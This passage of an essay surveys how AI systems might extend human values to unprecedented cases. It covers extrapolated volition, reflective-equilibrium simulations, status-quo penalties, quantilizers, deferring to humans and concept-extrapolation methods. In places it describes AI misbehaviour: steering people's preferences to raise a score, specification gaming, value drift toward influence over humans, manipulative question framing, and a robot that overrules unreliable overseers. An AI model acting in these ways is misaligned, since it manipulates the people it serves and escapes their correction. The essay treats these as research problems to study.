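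An AI could also influence which answer comes true. If its score depends on how well it satisfies the preferences X ends up with, it can raise the score by helping X or by steering X towards the kind of poverty that makes X easiest to please. Armstrong thinks this problem may have solutions. For instance, a designer might tell the AI to use the preferences X would have formed without its involvement. That would remove the incentive to steer X, but X could still become poor in several ways.

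Armstrong wants a method of combining these preferences that leads to an acceptable outcome whichever one gets priority. He doesn't declare any of them the true one.

The same difficulties apply to the servant. Some people now condemn such servants, and some of them may be wrongly picturing a miserable robot. People might approve of the servants after living with them for thirty years, but perhaps only because the company selling them had made the first models charming.

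### What Fred would want if he knew more

Idealizing theories are meant to avoid relying on either people's present opinions or whatever opinions they happen to form later. The best-known version in AI is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request but disappoint him, so in an ordinary sense he wants box B.

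Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky's theory can go well beyond correcting factual mistakes. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. An AI that could examine Fred's mind might predict that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the murder as part of what Fred wants. The theory's most attractive feature is that it corrects Fred by standards he already accepts.

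Yudkowsky also describes ways extrapolation can fail to give a clear answer. A person's extrapolated wishes may be unpredictable, which he calls spread. They may contradict each other, which he calls muddle, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. They may also be so far from the person's current thinking that nobody could explain them to that person.

Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone wants to know what AI he would design. He would need years of education, and versions of Fred whose lives went differently would probably design different AIs. Even so, Fred as he is now, who doesn't know what a paperclip is, would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. Extrapolating a person's wishes can rule out terrible answers without identifying a single best one. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, Yudkowsky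 would have the AI leave the options open.

How much people's values diverge may depend on how far the AI extrapolates them. The post *CEV* argues that agreement gets harder with further extrapolation, because people's abstract ideas about who they wish they were differ so widely. A commenter suggested combining people's present wishes first, then extrapolating the result. The order can change the answer. Suppose three people rate the servant's life at 4, 4 and 7, and reflection would push any rating below 4.5 down to 0 and any rating above it up to 10. Averaging first gives 5, which reflection then raises to 10. Reflecting first gives 0, 0 and 10, for an average of 3.3.

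Learning can also give people entirely new wishes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, could end up empty. If education turned the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it would be odd to say the hunter-gatherer had wanted to know about the board all along. For the theory to apply here, someone has to decide which changes count as learning what a person wants and which replace those wants with new ones.

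### Answers that don't depend on what people want

Moral realists can avoid this problem, because they believe that some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks or would think on reflection. If they are right, there may be a correct answer about the servant even if human values don't contain it, but it would be difficult to find.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate one reason for doubt with a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection acted like the pill, because it shaped our values according to what helped our ancestors reproduce and not according to moral truth. Dale and Saad call these arguments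 extremely controversial. If one of them succeeds, a learner could copy human values perfectly and still have little reason to trust its verdict on the servant.

Some philosophers respond to the worry that evolution led us away from an independent moral truth by adopting constructivism. On this view, moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual attitudes, so if evolution had given us different attitudes, the moral facts would have been different too. That removes the worry, but there is a single correct answer only if the procedure produces just one.

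### Caring about an answer that isn't objective

Armstrong and Carlsmith both allow that some cases may have no single correct answer, but Carlsmith thinks people can still care which answer an AI adopts. For instance, a family may have no rule about how to spend the first holiday after a death. No choice is correct, but most families would object if a stranger chose for them.

Carlsmith's argument also applies to how people reason about new cases. Alien engineers would probably come to assess the safety of new machines much as human engineers do, because bad methods eventually lead to failed predictions. In ethics, Carlsmith notes, researchers can observe which view people settle on, but not whether it is right. Teaching an AI to extend human concepts may therefore be more like raising it in a particular culture than teaching it physics.

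He suspects that the same is true of some questions that don't sound ethical. When science changes our picture of the world, the question of whether an old concept still applies may have no true answer, because it depends partly on whether we tend to keep using the concept. "Survival" could be such a concept for people considering lossy brain emulation.

If the correct method of extension is only "ours", someone has to say who "we" are. Carlsmith compares this to the familiar question of whose wishes an AI should follow, and doesn't try to settle it. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, who has long written about the role of philosophy in AI, objects that human traditions disagree so widely that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce every tradition, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

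Dai's argument assumes that the traditions can be wrong. If there is no objective standard, as Carlsmith suggests may be the case, two traditions could disagree about the servant without either being mistaken. But this wouldn't make it more acceptable for developers in one country to decide the matter for everyone.

### Turning many values into a few

People sometimes unify their separate values. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they recognised Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's theory. Ngo's clearest moral example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate concerns with the single aim of increasing welfare.

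This involves a trade-off between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping the values one already has. A person who valued honesty for its own sake might simplify their values by becoming a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. Without simplification, however, a person's values often don't settle what is right. Some people approve of diverting a trolley with a lever and disapprove of pushing a man in front of it, but also say that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. To be consistent, they need a further principle or must give up one of these views.

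A commenter asked why an agent that cares about three things would rewrite itself to care about a fourth that neatly summed them up, when it could keep its original values and use the summary as a shortcut. Ngo replied that the original values may not have made complete sense. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that animals were well fitted to their surroundings, and the theory of evolution both explained that idea and changed it.

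Another comment suggested that the urge to systematize morality may be a habit of educated Westerners. People can also handle conflicts by adding exceptions, as chess players add detail to their rules of thumb with experience. Ngo himself observes that people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, and thinks AI systems may systematize their values less than humans do.

Systematizing their values can give a person a verdict on the servant who wants to serve, but it doesn't show that their old values contained one. Someone who cares about both contentment and control might summarise those values as "people should get what they want" and approve of the servant, or as "people should run their own lives" and disapprove. Either principle fits most familiar lives fairly well.

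How an AI summarizes its values could matter even more. Ngo imagines an AI that values emotional connection with humans and appearing trustworthy, and combines these into a desire for influence over humans. Another AI, which values obedience and human morality, might come to value doing what humans would have wanted under ideal conditions. Each might behave much as it had before until a new situation arose.

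### Would people end up in the same place?

These disagreements suggest a test in which several copies of one person learn the same facts and consider the same arguments about the servant, but in different orders. If they all reach the same verdict, their original values probably determined it. If careful copies reach different verdicts, those verdicts depended on the order of reflection as well as on the original values. A researcher could then repeat the test with different starting opinions and different people to see how widely any agreement extends.

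The order in which someone considers examples could easily affect what they conclude about the digital servant. If they first think about sheepdogs, which people bred to enjoy their work, they may decide that there is nothing wrong with making a creature that likes to serve. If they first think about a brainwashed slave, they may decide that manufactured consent is worthless. In either case, they could later explain away the other example.

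The latent-variable view strictly requires agreement only among the copies, since different people may have different values. Yudkowsky's proposal needs agreement among people too, if it is to guide an AI that acts for everyone. Carlsmith would not be surprised if people who reflected in different ways reached different conclusions.

Nobody can copy people and have them reflect for decades, but philosophers have simulated a simplified version. They model reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a model in which each simulated person tries to maximise

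Z = 0.55·A + 0.35·S + 0.10·F

A measures how well the person's principles account for their judgments, S measures how much a few principles explain, and F measures how close the judgments remain to the original ones. In one example, someone believes that a bystander may divert a trolley to kill one person instead of five. They also believe that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save five workers. The person adopts the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. That principle fits the beliefs about the judge and the bridge but conflicts with the belief about diverting the trolley, so the person gives that belief up.

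Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting positions for each. Of the starting positions that led to a full equilibrium, 77 per cent led to only one. The others could lead to more than one, because the model sometimes had to choose at random between equally good adjustments. But among pairs in which each position led to exactly one equilibrium, only 27 per cent reached the same one.

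Reflection did bring positions closer together. The share of pairs that were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both positions without contradiction, rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Part of this increase was automatic, because a starting position that contradicted itself counted as incompatible with every other, while an equilibrium cannot contradict itself. In a separate experiment that tried every possible starting position, a typical set of arguments led 870 positions to 22 outcomes. But for every statement in the model, some outcomes included it and others included its denial.

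In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found less agreement. They simulated groups of ten people who classified cases described by five yes-or-no features. Each person's rule had a central case and a limit on how far other cases could differ from it. When a rule conflicted with an intuition, the person could change the rule, ignore the intuition or postpone the case.

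A shorter version with four features shows how people can come to disagree. Suppose a rule covers a central case, YYYN, and every case that differs from it in at most one feature. The person then meets NYYY, which differs in two features but intuitively belongs under the rule. Changing one feature of the central case, to make it either NYYN or YYYY, would bring NYYY under the rule. But only the rule centred on NYYN also covers NNYN. Two people who started with the same rule and the same intuition would therefore disagree about NNYN if they chose different centres, although neither made a mistake.

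When the ten people started with different rules, they usually ended in close to ten different equilibria. Starting with the same rule helped, but they still diverged more as they had more intuitions, because they had to choose how to resolve each conflict. They converged well only when they also had the same habits of reasoning, ranked the features in the same way and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to meet all these conditions.

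Both models probably understate how much real people would agree. Freivogel's starting positions were random, whereas humans share a biology and much of their experience. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people could never reconsider a case they had classified, which exaggerates the importance of early choices. The simulated people in both studies also never talked to each other, which might have produced more agreement. But the students who bid in groups to avoid an unpleasant noise also came to agree, and the prices they agreed on depended on an arbitrary number.

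Freivogel also found that giving more weight to S, which rewards simple principles with wide scope, made the final positions more compatible. This is the preference for simplicity that Ngo describes. People who all valued simplicity highly might therefore agree about the servant because they had discarded the same complications, and their agreement wouldn't show that those complications didn't matter.

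Dai worries that real moral change may be less orderly than either model. Someone's judgments might settle in different places depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, or never settle. Dai thinks people often compete for status by displaying moral virtue, and that this competition can push some accidental feature of their values to extremes. One of Dai's examples is respect for parents in China, which became so demanding that people admired someone who cut off some of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. This would have felt like moral progress to those involved. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai complains that the vast majority of people don't try to work out what is right through careful philosophical reasoning.

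Another researcher replied that such extremes often involve fear, and that people caught up in them hide inner conflicts. If so, better conditions for reflection might prevent the worst results. Dai doubted this, because many people seem to take part wholeheartedly. The disagreement matters for extrapolated volition, since an AI that predicts how people would develop together has to decide which social pressures to include. Yudkowsky would let people's own extrapolated wishes help decide that, but the same pressures could have shaped those wishes.

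In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) also doubt that everyone will come to agree. If no moral facts are independent of people's attitudes, they think people with diverse starting points are unlikely to converge on the very specific values that a nearly ideal future would require. If there are such facts, the correct view may be too alien to motivate anyone. They find it more plausible that some people will converge and then bargain with the rest, though threats and extortion could undo the benefits. By bargaining, people could agree on a treaty about digital servants without agreeing on whether the servants' lives were good.

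### What is at stake when there is no answer

An AI may still be able to decide a case wrongly when people's values leave it open. Carlsmith points out that people already get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a particular remark was dishonest, and society carries on. Such mistakes can do harm, but they threaten the whole future only if they lead people permanently in the wrong direction. An AI also doesn't need subtle philosophy to know that killing everyone or lying about its motives is wrong.

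Armstrong agrees that many open cases are mild, but not all. Imperfect brain emulation could end death and most suffering, but it could also destroy much of what people value in themselves before anyone had thought the changes through. Armstrong asks, too, whether people should accept a 1 per cent higher risk of human extinction to avoid a race of willing slaves. The moral status of such a race is unclear, while human extinction is obviously important.

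Carlsmith's reasoning works best when the features that make a case unclear also make it less important, as with a computer pattern that may or may not count as alive. Armstrong's cases are unclear because they involve both a huge possible benefit and a huge possible loss. Suppose that a world of imperfect copies could rate anywhere from −100 to 100, depending on which acceptable way of extending human values is used, with today's world at 0. Even if no fact makes any of these ratings correct, people could create that world, come to rate it at −100, and be unable to go back.

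Carlsmith makes his own exceptions for decisions that people may be unable to reverse, such as early rules for settling space. He is most concerned about manipulation. A highly capable AI that wants to respect people's judgment might ask them how to proceed. But it might also be able to predict that they would approve of digital servants if it explained the matter one way and disapprove if it explained it another way. Even if both explanations were accurate, the AI would influence the answer by choosing between them.

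## Can a learner recognise such situations and hold back?

When an AI system might make a change that people can't undo, it could avoid the doubtful situation, choose an option that looks acceptable under several value models, or ask people what they want, instead of taking the option its own value model scores highest. But it first has to recognise which situations are doubtful, and current systems are bad at this.

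### A penalty for ambiguous situations

In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong proposes automatically penalising any situation where the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold, as happens with slavery in the case of the willing servant. A learner following this rule would prefer machines without consciousness to willing slaves, and meat grown in a vat to animals that want to be eaten.

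Without the penalty, the learner might rate keeping the servant as nearly neutral. Some of the usual reasons against slavery no longer apply to the servant, and its happiness counts in favour of keeping it, so only a weak objection remains. A modest benefit such as cheap labour could outweigh that objection.

Armstrong admits that the penalty partly overrides people's preferences, since they may not dislike ambiguity. But it applies only "initially at least", and other considerations can outweigh it. For instance, the old associations around sexuality have already broken down, and people may be perfectly happy with the result after thinking about it. The penalty also mainly concerns whether to enter a situation. Armstrong thinks people can prefer that willing slaves never exist without wanting to alter any that do.

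*Toy model piece #3* gives a numerical example of the rule. Each possible world has between 0 and 100 smiling people, and either art or chocolate. The present world has art and 45 smiling people. Across the 11 nearby worlds, which have art and 40 to 50 smiling people, people prefer more smiles, and the score rises from −1 to 1. The other 191 worlds score 0 because this preference doesn't cover them. Armstrong then adds a second preference, for nearby worlds over distant ones, which scores each nearby world 1 and each distant world −11/191, or about −0.06.

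| World | Score for smiles alone | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Art, 50 smiling | 1 | 2 |
| Art, 45 smiling (the present) | 0 | 1 |
| Art, 40 smiling | −1 | 0 |
| Any distant world | 0 | −0.06 |

If worlds are scored on smiles alone, a distant world ties with the present and scores higher than the five nearby worlds with fewer smiles. With this scoring, an AI that expected a few people to stop smiling would therefore prefer to turn the world into something nobody had considered. The penalty puts every distant world below every nearby one, but the margin for the worst nearby world is only 0.06. Armstrong calls this "a close-run thing" and suggests scaling the penalty differently from ordinary preferences.

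The margin is small because the model scales preferences so that, in both sets of scores, the best world is exactly 1 above the average. The margin then equals 11 divided by the number of distant worlds, so a million distant worlds would reduce it to about 0.00001. There are far more ways for the world to be strange than to be roughly as it is now, so a realistic version would need a much heavier penalty.

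The model also takes the boundary between near and distant worlds as given. A world with art and 51 smiling people counts as distant, so the AI would prefer 40 people smiling to 51, although one more smile raises no moral puzzle. A real learner would have to work out for itself where the associations stop holding.

A learner might start from what usually happens. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* outlines a project with simulated worlds in which sushi and vases travel on conveyor belts. People usually eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on unsafe belts. From this, a learner might infer that it should leave the sushi alone but rescue the vase. Armstrong expects such a learner to be far too conservative at first. For example, an AI surgeon might hurt its patients so that they had the usual amount of pain after an operation.

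### Scoring by the worst plausible model

A learner can also be cautious by keeping several value models. It scores each option under every model, takes the lowest score, and picks the option for which that score is highest. In the running example, an agent designing a digital mind has 10 units to divide between contentment and control. Suppose it considers three models plausible: contentment alone, control alone, and the average of the two.

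| Design (contentment, control) | Contentment alone | Control alone | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), the servant | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (2, 8) | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The agent now chooses (5, 5) without having to identify which model is right. An agent that used contentment alone would build the servant.

The rule isn't neutral between the models, though. The lowest of these three scores is always the lower of contentment and control, so the agent behaves exactly as if it believed that a good life needs both. A hedonist would say the agent had given up half the value of the servant's life. The result also depends on how the models' scales compare. If the first model gave only half a point for each unit of contentment, the agent would choose roughly (6.7, 3.3).

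A bigger problem is deciding which models are plausible. Consider a model that scores all four familiar lives as people do but gives −1,000 to any life with more than 4 points of either feature. It fits the data perfectly, because none of the familiar lives has more than 4. But any division of 10 units puts at least 5 into one feature, so if this model counts as plausible, every design has a lowest score of −1,000. If building nothing scores zero, the agent builds nothing. Excluding this model as absurd requires a judgment about lives outside the data, which the learner lacked in the first place.

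Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied the worst-case rule in a more general form:

max over S of the min over I of E[U(a) + I(a)], with actions a chosen by S

Here U is the score that designers wrote down, I is everything they care about but left out, and S is the system's strategy, which gives each action a probability. The system sees people demonstrating the task. Carey assumes that the demonstrations do tolerably well on I, averaging no lower than some −k.

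If the values of I are limited only by this condition, copying the demonstrations in exactly the same proportions is the only strategy with a guarantee. Every other strategy has an infinitely bad worst case. Suppose people use two methods equally often and the system uses the first 60 per cent of the time. If I is −1,000 for the first method and +1,000 for the second, people average zero and the system averages −200. The demonstrations don't rule out values in the billions, which would make the system's loss far larger. With no limit on what designers might have left out, the system can't do even a familiar thing slightly more often than people do and keep the guarantee.

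### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

A less extreme form of caution is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A maximizer would take whichever action had the highest expected profit. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those that human traders take, ranks them by expected profit, and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top tenth if q is 0.1.

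This limits how much more likely any action can become:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

D(a) is the action's probability in ordinary behaviour, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. When q is 0.1, the quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour causes an average of k harm that the score ignores, the quantilizer causes an average of at most k/q. Suppose a company's engineers would ordinarily consider 1,000 designs equally often, and the design with the highest score is a disaster. A maximizer always picks that design, while a quantilizer with q at 0.1 picks it one time in 100.

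*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but searching hard for the best apple by a faulty measure might turn up only bad ones.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but scored points for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. Systems that maximized the score exploited it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. Compared with simply imitating the demonstrations, quantilizers did substantially better with the hopping robot, where they copied the top 1 per cent, but somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

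The k/q guarantee covers hidden harms but not hidden benefits. Carey proved that if the score mostly underrates actions, either imitation or full maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. A system with a 1 per cent chance of disaster on each choice has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent choices.

The main difficulty in unprecedented situations is that *Embedded Agency* doesn't say where the trusted range of ordinary actions should come from. If the range is the software that companies sell today, the quantilizer will never build the servant, but it will never build the (5, 5) mind either. For some decisions, such as how to divide up galaxies, there are no customary actions to draw on. A quantilizer may help to keep a system out of unprecedented situations, but it offers little guidance once the system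 is in one.

There are also practical obstacles. In a 2026 discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, someone who has proposed a different approach to cautious AI called training a quantilizer an open problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation probably isn't an efficient safety measure, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts. The paper reports better results from training that ignores distant outcomes and rewards an agent for steps that an overseer approves, but this works only if the overseer can judge the steps.

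### Noticing the novelty that matters

A system could also hold back only when its plan contains an unusual step. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes an AI that has learned from examples to move a box along the ground and then gains the ability to fly. A conservative plan would keep to the ground. If a loophole led the AI to plan to turn everything within reach into pink cars, a step like dismantling stars would be so unlike the examples that the AI wouldn't take it automatically.

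Nearly every real situation is new in some way, so a system that stopped whenever it met something unfamiliar would be useless. A useful system has to notice novelty that bears on people's values. For example, flying and dismantling stars are both new, but only dismantling stars is alarming.

Distance from the training cases is a poor guide to when a learner should hold back. A life at (40, 40) is about 51 units from the nearest familiar life, while the contented servant's is only 7.2 units away. Yet the four simple models of a good life agree about the first and disagree about the servant's. A learner that relied on disagreement between models would therefore hold back on the servant's life, whereas one that relied on distance would be more cautious about the other. But checking for disagreement works only if the models differ on the feature that matters. If they had all learned to count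 only contentment, they would agree that the servant's life was excellent.

A learner that asks for help when it is unsure may ask too late. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, the game in which agents ignore a coin that is no longer at the far right. They let such an agent ask for help from a second agent trained on levels with the coin moved. They first had the agent ask when it was unsure what to do next, using five measures of uncertainty. Every measure helped, but the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, long after it had passed the coin.

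They then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what training images normally look like and flags unusual ones. They ran one version on the game's image and another on the agent's internal representation of it. Both did better than the uncertainty measures, but neither did better than asking at random moments.

To see how much better a system could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the altered levels themselves to decide when to ask. The one given the game's image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent, and tended to ask near ledges. Both did far better than the other methods, but the second seems to have done so without detecting the coin. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal representation didn't include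 the coin, because the agent had never needed to distinguish it from the wall.

A value model trained only on lives in which contentment and control rise together might similarly not represent control separately, in which case it couldn't detect that the servant has none. Language models probably do represent control separately, since people often write about freedom, so the CoinRun result may understate their ability to recognise such situations, although they would still have to use that representation at the right moment.

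Developers can also build reward models that estimate the uncertainty in their scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) distinguishes a model's lack of knowledge from irreducible randomness in the data. But the standard statistical model of preferences builds in the latent-variable view by giving every answer one fixed score and treating any inconsistency in people's choices as noise. A reward model built on it can represent ignorance of how people value the servant, but not the possibility that they have no settled value for it.

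Rewording a situation might reveal some of these cases, because a verdict that changes with the wording is probably arbitrary. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies this idea to pairs of answers and looks for features in a model's internal activity that signal an unstable preference. Libert and colleagues nearly reversed some models' decisions by rewording scenarios, but they designed those scenarios so that a model couldn't hedge or present both sides. A deployed system could instead try several wordings before acting, and stop if they led to different decisions.

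Language models may answer a question even when they can recognise that it is unclear. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?", which doesn't give a year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, they nearly always did so without seeking clarification. Claude models sought it most often, but for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Giving them relevant passages from Wikipedia made them ask even less often.

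Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards models for answers people find useful, and so teaches them not to express uncertainty. If they are right, a system that gets better at recognising such situations won't necessarily hold back. The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind the current frontier, and supplying a missing year is much easier than supplying a missing value.

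*What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested models on social situations, where the ambiguity is closer to the moral kind. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash interpreted other people's behaviour from evidence that fitted more than one reading. Only 9 of their 72 responses left the interpretation open. The others tended to settle on one reading or give advice that assumed it. The sample is small, but a value model that handled the servant's case this way would give no sign that the case was doubtful.

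### Asking people

If a system does notice that the servant is a doubtful case, whether it should ask a person depends on how uncertain it is and how much it trusts that person's answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses a game in which a robot can act, do nothing, or defer to a person who either approves the action or switches the robot off. The robot always defers if the person is fully rational, but if the person sometimes makes mistakes, it defers only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants.

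In an example with invented numbers, the robot thinks building a certain mind is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| How often the person judges wrongly | Expected value of acting without asking | Expected value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 3 |
| 30 per cent of the time | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50 per cent of the time | 1 | 0.5 |

The robot does better to ask if the person is reasonably reliable. A robot certain that the mind was worth 6 would never ask anyone who made mistakes, because it would expect a wrong answer to prevent something good.

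The last row is a problem in unprecedented situations. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who must choose between options they can't compare will look irrational, because they may choose differently each time. Someone with no settled view of the servant might approve of it on Monday and reject it on Tuesday. A robot that took this for a 50 per cent error rate would stop asking and build the mind, overruling people in the cases where their values are unsettled. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want systems to allow for incomplete preferences by letting people answer that they can't compare the options.

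Carlsmith thinks that AI systems unsure about a philosophical question will often be able to ask humans, but he gives three reasons why this sometimes won't work. People may be unable to understand the case, for example if a superintelligent AI has to decide whether some strange interaction with a million bots, through a very complex data structure, counts as manipulation. There may be no time to ask. The way the AI phrases the question may also determine the answer, so asking about manipulation could itself be manipulative.

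Planning can reduce some of these obstacles more than others. A shortage of time matters less if people give instructions in advance, but they can do that only for cases they foresee. A simplified explanation may make a case understandable, but the AI has to choose what to leave out, which again raises the problem of how it frames the question.

An AI could test for that problem by putting the same question to different groups of people in different words. If they all gave the same answer, the wording probably hadn't determined it. If their answers varied with the wording, as the payment people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise varied with an arbitrary number, the AI would have learned that people had no firm view. It still wouldn't know what to do, and the test's result would depend on which wordings it had chosen to try.

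People may also need experience or a long debate before they can answer. Britain, for example, passed its law on embryo research twelve years after the first IVF birth. Questions like this call for a political process, and an AI that asked one would have to wait for that process to finish.

### When waiting is also a choice

Holding back favours whatever already exists. Armstrong defends this as an explicit bias towards the status quo in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, arguing that it is better to be prudent about what our values are.

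A commenter tested the bias by reversing the situation, asking whether we should change a world where everyone was happy and nobody could conceive of liberty into ours, if we already lived there. If we would refuse to move in either direction, we may just be attached to whichever world we already have. The commenter eventually agreed that such cases are ambiguous and that some bias is justified, but worried that it would rule out any change that makes someone worse off.

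Armstrong replied that the rule fixes people's present values as the starting point but still lets a learner trade some of them against others. The aim is to work out the values that particular people have at a particular time, so giving those values priority over ones that people might have had isn't arbitrary. This answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't justify favouring the present world.

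The history of IVF suggests that a heavy penalty can also prevent the experience that would have outweighed it. In 1970, Armstrong's rule would presumably have penalised conceiving a child in a dish, but only trying the procedure could produce the healthy births that reassured people.

Small trials may be a reasonable compromise where people can stop them. A few IVF births could teach doctors a great deal without committing society as a whole. A trial of the digital servant would be harder to end, because the engineers would have to switch off a mind that wanted to continue or change what it wanted.

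In some situations, no option preserves the status quo. In Libert and colleagues' chemical leak, for example, waiting for the legal review could also do harm. If imperfect brain emulation became possible, people who might have been copied would die during any delay. If one government waits for moral certainty before settling space, others may claim it first.

Armstrong's penalty does not help when every available future is strange. In the toy model, all distant worlds have the same score, so an AI choosing among them would be indifferent. The worst-plausible-model rule can still rank them if someone has decided which models are plausible. It would often favour arrangements that people could later undo, such as a space treaty that expires after fifty years unless its members renew it. But by then the first settlers might be too powerful for anyone to make them give up what they had taken.

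## Can a learner be taught to extend human values well?

Holding back doesn't help a learner when every available option is new, so it also needs a way to extend human values. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes the general skill as taking a concept, feature or goal from the context that defined it and extending it safely to a wider one. In the paper's example, a police AI that still equates death with a stopped heart would arrest transplant surgeons, even though their patients are soon walking about. The AI would need to extend the concept of death to the operating theatre while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Armstrong, a co-author, uses the term "value generalisation" for doing this correctly when the concept is a value and the situation is new to both the AI and people.

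### Several extensions, then a choice

In concept extrapolation, the learner first generates several rules that all fit the training cases but disagree about new ones. It then uses further information, such as a small number of correct answers for the new cases, to choose among them. Lee et al. built a method of this kind, DivDis, for images and text in *Diversify and Disambiguate*.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes photographs in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". A program that learns to sort them could be classifying by the faces or by the words. Given a frowning face marked "happy", an ordinary classifier gives only one answer. A program that extrapolates would produce two classifiers, one that uses the faces and one that uses the words, and a person could choose between them by labelling one mismatched photograph. That label would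 also determine how to classify all the other mismatched photographs.

Choosing among the four simple models of a good life from the running example takes slightly more information. If people rate the contented servant's life, with contentment 10 and control 0, as worth 0, two models still fit. One values a life by its control score alone, and the other by the lower of its two scores. The learner could then ask about a life with contentment 0 and control 10, which has a value of 10 under the first model and 0 under the second. Two answers are therefore enough to choose among the four models, provided that people have an answer to each question.

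### Birds and backgrounds

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, explain how a program can generate the competing rules. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) trains two classifiers together, both of which must label the training images correctly. It also gives them unlabelled images from the new setting, where features that always matched in training sometimes conflict. ACE repeatedly picks the unlabelled images on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains each to be more confident in its own answer. A small accidental difference between the classifiers can then grow until one responds to the bird in a photograph and the other to the background.

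One test used Waterbirds, a collection of photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. The researchers gave the classifiers labels only for the birds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on test photographs. The last column gives that percentage for the combination of bird and background on which each method did worst.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
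|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE learned to recognise backgrounds well without any background labels, but its developers have to specify the minimum share of new images on which the features conflict. In tests on six datasets where the features had matched perfectly in training, a version that assumed at least 50 per cent did best when that was true and poorly when conflicts were rarer. The researchers also used the correct test answers to work out which classifier had learned which feature, so these tests measured how well ACE generates rules, not how well anyone could choose between them.

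Daniels and colleagues warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that generating more rules didn't fix the weaknesses of such methods in practice. Results depended heavily on the unlabelled data and the learning algorithm, and using the second-best algorithm lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

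### The coin again

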